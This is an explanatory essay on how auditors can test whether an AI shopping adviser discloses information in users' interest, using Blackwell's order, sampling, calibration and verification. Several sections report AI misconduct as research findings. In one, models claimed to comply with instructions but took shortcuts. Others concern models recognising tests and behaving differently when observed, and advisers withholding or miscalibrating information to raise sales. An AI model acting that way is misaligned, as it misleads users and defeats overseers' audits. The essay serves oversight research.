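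A linear program solves this problem too if the auditor can list the states, but twenty stocks of three possible types have about 3.5 billion combinations. Dughmi and Xu show that an efficient algorithm still exists if the stocks are independent and all have the same distribution. If they are independent but have different distributions, computing the exact value of the best signal is *#P-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Nobody expects to find an efficient method for that. The proof uses payoffs for which the adviser's and user's interests conflict almost entirely, so it doesn't show that the problem is this hard when short-term and long-term interests mostly agree.

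Dughmi and Xu also give an approximate method that draws sample cases and solves the linear program for the sample. It comes within any chosen margin of the best value if users will follow advice that is worse for them than another option by up to that margin. With ten options, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a margin of 0.1, their guarantee requires about 1.5 billion sample cases. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case. But if users will only follow advice that is no worse for them than any other option, no fixed number of samples is always enough to get close to the best value.

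Proving a violation is easier than proving compliance. An auditor who finds one feasible signal that serves users better has shown that the adviser's signal isn't user-optimal, even if they can't find the best one.

### Why isn't one conversation enough?

An auditor who catches the adviser recommending a laptop it knew was unsuitable has only weak evidence of a violation, because an adviser can sometimes do this and still meet a benchmark. The most profitable signal that matches an 80% accurate review recommends two in seven of the unsuitable products. The original sales-maximising signal, which violates this benchmark, recommends three in seven, so it is only 1.5 times as likely to recommend an unsuitable product.

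A single omission doesn't prove a breach of full disclosure either. If an adviser mentions failure rates only when they are high, anyone who knows this policy can infer from its silence that the rate is low. To prove a breach, the auditor has to compare at least two conversations. If the adviser sends the same message about a laptop that often fails and one that rarely does, users can't work out the failure rate from it.

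One case can be enough to show that an adviser broke a very strict rule. For example, a rule might require that, in every state, the user does at least as well with the adviser as they would if it stayed silent. Even one purchase of an unsuitable product on the adviser's recommendation would break that rule.

### How would an audit work?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the shopping adviser is at least as informative as an 80% accurate review. The auditor first invents 400 laptops, half suitable for a typical user and half unsuitable, and puts the relevant facts in documents that the adviser can read. Because the laptops don't exist, the adviser can't know anything else about them. Within each half, the mix of prices and faults should resemble the mix in the adviser's real work.

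The auditor then asks about each laptop in a separate conversation, as an ordinary user would, logs the replies and groups them by meaning. Suppose every reply amounts to either "Buy it" or "Skip it", and the adviser recommends all 200 suitable laptops and 86 of the 200 unsuitable ones. The estimated signal is

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.43&0.57\end{pmatrix}.$$

To test it against the benchmark, the auditor runs the linear program for known signals or calculates the deficiency. In this example, the calculation is simple. Let $r$ be the share of unsuitable laptops that the adviser recommends. The best imitation of the review turns every warning into a bad review and every recommendation into a good one with probability $0.8-\delta$. Good reviews are then too rare by $\delta$ for suitable laptops and too common by $r(0.8-\delta)-0.2$ for unsuitable ones. The larger error is smallest when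 the two are equal, which gives

$$\delta=\frac{0.8r-0.2}{1+r}\quad\text{for } r\ge 0.25.$$

An adviser that uses a single form of recommendation and gives it to every suitable laptop therefore complies only if it recommends at most a quarter of the unsuitable ones. This adviser recommends 43% of them, so its deficiency is about 0.10.

Finally, the auditor reports a margin of error. With 200 unsuitable laptops, the 95% interval for $r$ runs from 0.36 to 0.50, and the deficiency is between about 0.07 and 0.13, so the adviser clearly fails. If there were only 20 unsuitable laptops and the adviser recommended 9 of them, the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.67, and the auditor couldn't rule out compliance. For signals with more messages, the auditor can estimate the margin by *bootstrapping*, repeatedly drawing new samples from the logged conversations and seeing how much the result varies.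 Hasani Balyani and colleagues planned 1,000 such samples for each of their intervals.

Close cases need more data. An adviser that recommends two of every seven unsuitable laptops, always in the same words, narrowly fails, and the auditor would need about 615 unsuitable laptops for a 50% chance of showing this. An adviser that recommends one in five complies, but the auditor would need about 250 for a 50% chance of confirming that. When the interval includes both compliance and violation, the regulator has to decide whether to treat the adviser as compliant.

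Reporting a deficiency with its interval is more useful than reporting only a pass or fail. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) likewise treats Blackwell's order as the exact case of a theory that is mainly useful for measuring how far one signal falls short of another.

When there are only two states, the auditor can also report which users lose. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tests Blackwell's order by comparing signals on decisions in which the user switches actions at a single threshold. Compared with the review, the sales-maximising signal is better for shoppers who buy whenever the probability is above 0.2, because its warnings are always right. It is worse for shoppers whose threshold is between about 0.27 and 0.63. Neither signal is better for everyone, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026)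 argues that this is the right conclusion in such cases. Its example is medical classification, where the threshold for treatment varies.

### What if every answer is worded differently?

Language models phrase the same advice in many ways. If the auditor treated every distinct wording as a separate message, each of the 400 replies might occur only once. Each reply would then seem to reveal whether the laptop it described was suitable, so even an adviser that wrote at random would appear to disclose everything.

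Researchers who measure how much information computer systems leak have the same problem. *F-BLEAU* (2019) explains that counting how often each output follows each input requires too many examples when a system has many possible inputs and outputs.

A better method is to learn what the replies mean from some conversations and test that interpretation on others. Hasani Balyani and colleagues split their data into five parts so that no reply's true score influenced its own interpretation. As a control, they also included an adviser with no bias, which should reveal everything, and this showed that the method based on numerical summaries was faulty.

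Grouping replies is a form of garbling, so it can only remove information. If the grouped replies match the benchmark on new cases, the full replies do too. But if they fall short, the auditor may have missed a distinction between replies. For example, the most profitable adviser that matches the 80% accurate review makes both strong and weak recommendations. An auditor who counted "excellent choice" and "reasonable choice" as the same message would wrongly fail it.

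An adviser can also pass the audit because the auditor's software detects patterns in the replies that users overlook. Having ordinary users sort the replies would be safer, because the audit would then measure what people can learn from them.

An auditor can check a welfare floor for one known goal without grouping replies. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to estimate the value of a system's outputs for a chosen payoff function without looking inside the system. The method trains a program to make good decisions from the outputs. Applied to an adviser, it would estimate what a skilled reader could gain from the replies, although real users might gain less.

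Sampling has another limit, which better grouping can't remove. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate a worst-case measure of leakage in general, mainly because an extremely rare input can change its value. If one laptop model in a million catches fire and the adviser never mentions it, an audit of typical cases will almost certainly miss the omission. An auditor can deliberately add the rare cases they think of, but may still miss others.

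### How can an auditor tell what the adviser knew?

When an adviser recommends real laptops, it may draw on its training data, web pages or the operator's private records, and users may not be able to tell from its answers which it used. The adviser's account of what it read may also be wrong.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six language models to follow instructions such as opening files one at a time. None complied under the default conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to comply in all ten sessions, then took a shortcut in each one. Nine people who read only the replies failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied, but the difference was visible in logs of the models' actions. This is a single-author preprint, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

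Shin also argues from information theory that no reader could reliably detect the problem from the text alone, which seems too strong. The theorem shows only that no analysis can extract more information about a model's actions than its text contains, and the text sometimes contains a lot. If an auditor plants an error in a file and the reply reports it, the model has probably read that part of the file. Shin's benchmark plants errors for this purpose.

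Logs can show that the adviser opened a page listing a laptop's failure rate, but not what it had already learned in training or whether the failure rate affected its answer.

Looking inside the model might reveal more. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether six open-weight models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. They built simple detectors from each model's internal activity, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. The best detector for each model could tell a test prompt from an ordinary one more than 70% of the time when given one of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign that it had recognised a test, and the detector's scores barely predicted which replies would give such a sign.

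A model's internal activity can therefore carry information that isn't in its words. A similar detector might show whether an adviser had registered a laptop's failure rate, but it would have to be much more accurate to prove this for a single conversation. The auditor would also need access to the model's internals, which operators of commercial models may refuse to give.

### Does the adviser behave the same way outside the test?

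An adviser that can recognise a test could be candid with auditors but selective in what it tells customers. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs too often included statements that it was being tested.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the blind spot of every method that relies on observing behaviour. It cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity, which made it act during a test as it did with real users. This remedy also requires access to the model's internals.

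Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, though. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they believed they were being observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. These findings may not hold for an adviser trained to sell, so auditors should check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test instead of assuming either answer.

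Even if the model does not detect an audit, the operator could also cheat by sending conversations from an auditor's account to a more candid model. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts.

Auditors can look for both problems by comparing test conversations with a random sample of real ones. If the adviser recommends 30% of products in tests but 60% in real conversations about a similar mix, the test results are poor evidence of how it behaves in real use. With 1,000 conversations of each kind, a gap of about 4 percentage points would be large enough to distinguish from chance. Auditors can make this comparison without knowing which of the real products were suitable.

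### What can message frequencies show?

Lin and Liu's theory of credible persuasion also relies on how often the sender sends each message. In a version of their model, a receiver who sees that these frequencies differ from what the sender announced can punish the sender by treating its messages as uninformative. An adviser that promised to recommend 60% of products would therefore be caught if it recommended all of them.

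Frequencies don't show which products the adviser recommended. If it recommends a share $q$ of products, with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.7, an obedient user's payoff can be anywhere from $0.7-q$ to $1.3-q$. That range is 0.6 wide whatever $q$ is, so a frequency check on its own reveals little about welfare.

An adviser's overall record of recommendations is more informative if the adviser prefers to recommend suitable products. Lin and Liu give the example of a school that gains 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one. The school would lose by passing weak students in place of strong ones, so employers who see the overall grades can trust it not to. A regulator could create a similar incentive by making operators refund half of their commission when a customer returns an unsuitable laptop.

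Even then, the adviser could use its sales-maximising signal, because the school's best policy has the same form and is credible. Frequency checks can help hold an adviser to its policy, but they don't make that policy good for users.

### What does calibration guarantee?

Advisers that state probabilities are easier to audit. Such an adviser is *perfectly calibrated* if every probability it states matches how often the outcome occurs. For example, 70% of the products it calls "70% likely to suit you" do suit the user. An auditor can test this from predictions and outcomes, without knowing what the adviser knew. The user doesn't need to know the adviser's policy either, because they can take its predictions at face value. For these reasons, Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, describe calibration as a weaker and more practical form of commitment.

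But a calibrated adviser can still withhold almost everything it knows. In Feng and Tang's example, an outcome's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, and the adviser knows which. If it always says "0.6", it is perfectly calibrated but tells the user nothing new. The sales-maximising shopping adviser can also be perfectly calibrated. It says "50%" about every product it wants to sell, exactly half of which are suitable, and "0%" about the rest. The user still gets only 0.7. Perfect calibration guarantees only that a trusting user does no worse than the silence baseline.

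Any real test must allow some error. Feng and Tang measure it by the average gap between the stated probability $p$ and the true frequency $\kappa(p)$, and suppose that the adviser may use a budget of $\varepsilon$:

$$E\,|\kappa(p)-p|\le\varepsilon.$$

For a trusting shopper, a budget of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.2 lets the adviser raise sales to $0.6+2\varepsilon$, which lowers the shopper's payoff to $0.7-2\varepsilon$. With a budget of 0.05, the adviser can say "50%" about 70% of all products, although only 43% of those are suitable. The shopper's payoff falls to 0.60, below the silence baseline.

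When the adviser's payoff depends only on what the user does, Feng and Tang find that its best policy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in the middle accurately. An auditor could look for this pattern, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because machine-learning models often show it anyway. Allowing the adviser more calibration error doesn't always hurt the user. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, the user does better with some error than with perfect calibration.

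*Decision calibration* focuses on errors that affect what users do. For each type of user and each action, it compares the average prediction with the average outcome across all cases where that user would take that action. For the original shopper, products rated 50% or higher must, on average, suit them as often as predicted, but the ratings "62%" and "64%" needn't each be exact.

*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows how to enforce decision calibration using data. One part of its algorithm, the auditor, looks for violations, and another adjusts the predictions. Quadrupling the sample size halves the sampling error, which grows only slowly with the number of user types. But the algorithm is designed to find decision-calibrated predictions that persuade well, so an adviser could pass this test and still disclose information selectively.

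Both tests also need outcomes for products that users didn't buy. If the adviser says "0%" and everyone skips the laptop, nobody learns whether it would have suited them. The auditor would have to use test cases or get independent assessments.

### Could software verification prove compliance?

Computer scientists use *quantitative information flow* to study how much a program's outputs reveal about its secret inputs. They often rank programs by the reverse of Blackwell's order, because a secure program should reveal less. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) counts one system as at least as safe as another if the first is a garbling of the second.

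*Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) calls the garbling matrix a *witness*. For an adviser, the witness is the matrix $M$ that turns its signal into the benchmark. An operator could publish $M$ as a certificate, and anyone who knew both signals could check it by multiplying two matrices. The certificate would not show that the adviser complies if the operator had misreported the adviser's signal.

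Verification tries to avoid this weakness by analysing the program itself. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) finds that checking whether one program leaks more than another under every distribution of inputs is easier than checking exactly how much a program leaks. This suggests that comparing an adviser with a reference program might be easier than enforcing an absolute level of disclosure. However, the comparison uses entropy-based measures. Rauh and colleagues showed that when a system's outputs are random, as a language model's are, a signal can have more mutual information for every prior without being better for every decision.

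A proof about a program covers every input, including rare ones that a sample would miss. It also holds if the program behaves differently when tested, because it does not rely on watching the program run. But language models are hard to verify this way, because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of explicit rules that a verifier can follow.

Verification could still work for a small conventional program that runs alongside the model. For example, the program could look up each laptop's failure rate in a database and attach it to the answer, and a verifier could prove that it always does so. A Bayesian user who reads without effort would then do at least as well on average as with the recorded rate alone, whatever the model wrote. The proof wouldn't show that the database was accurate, or that real users noticed the figure below a persuasive recommendation.
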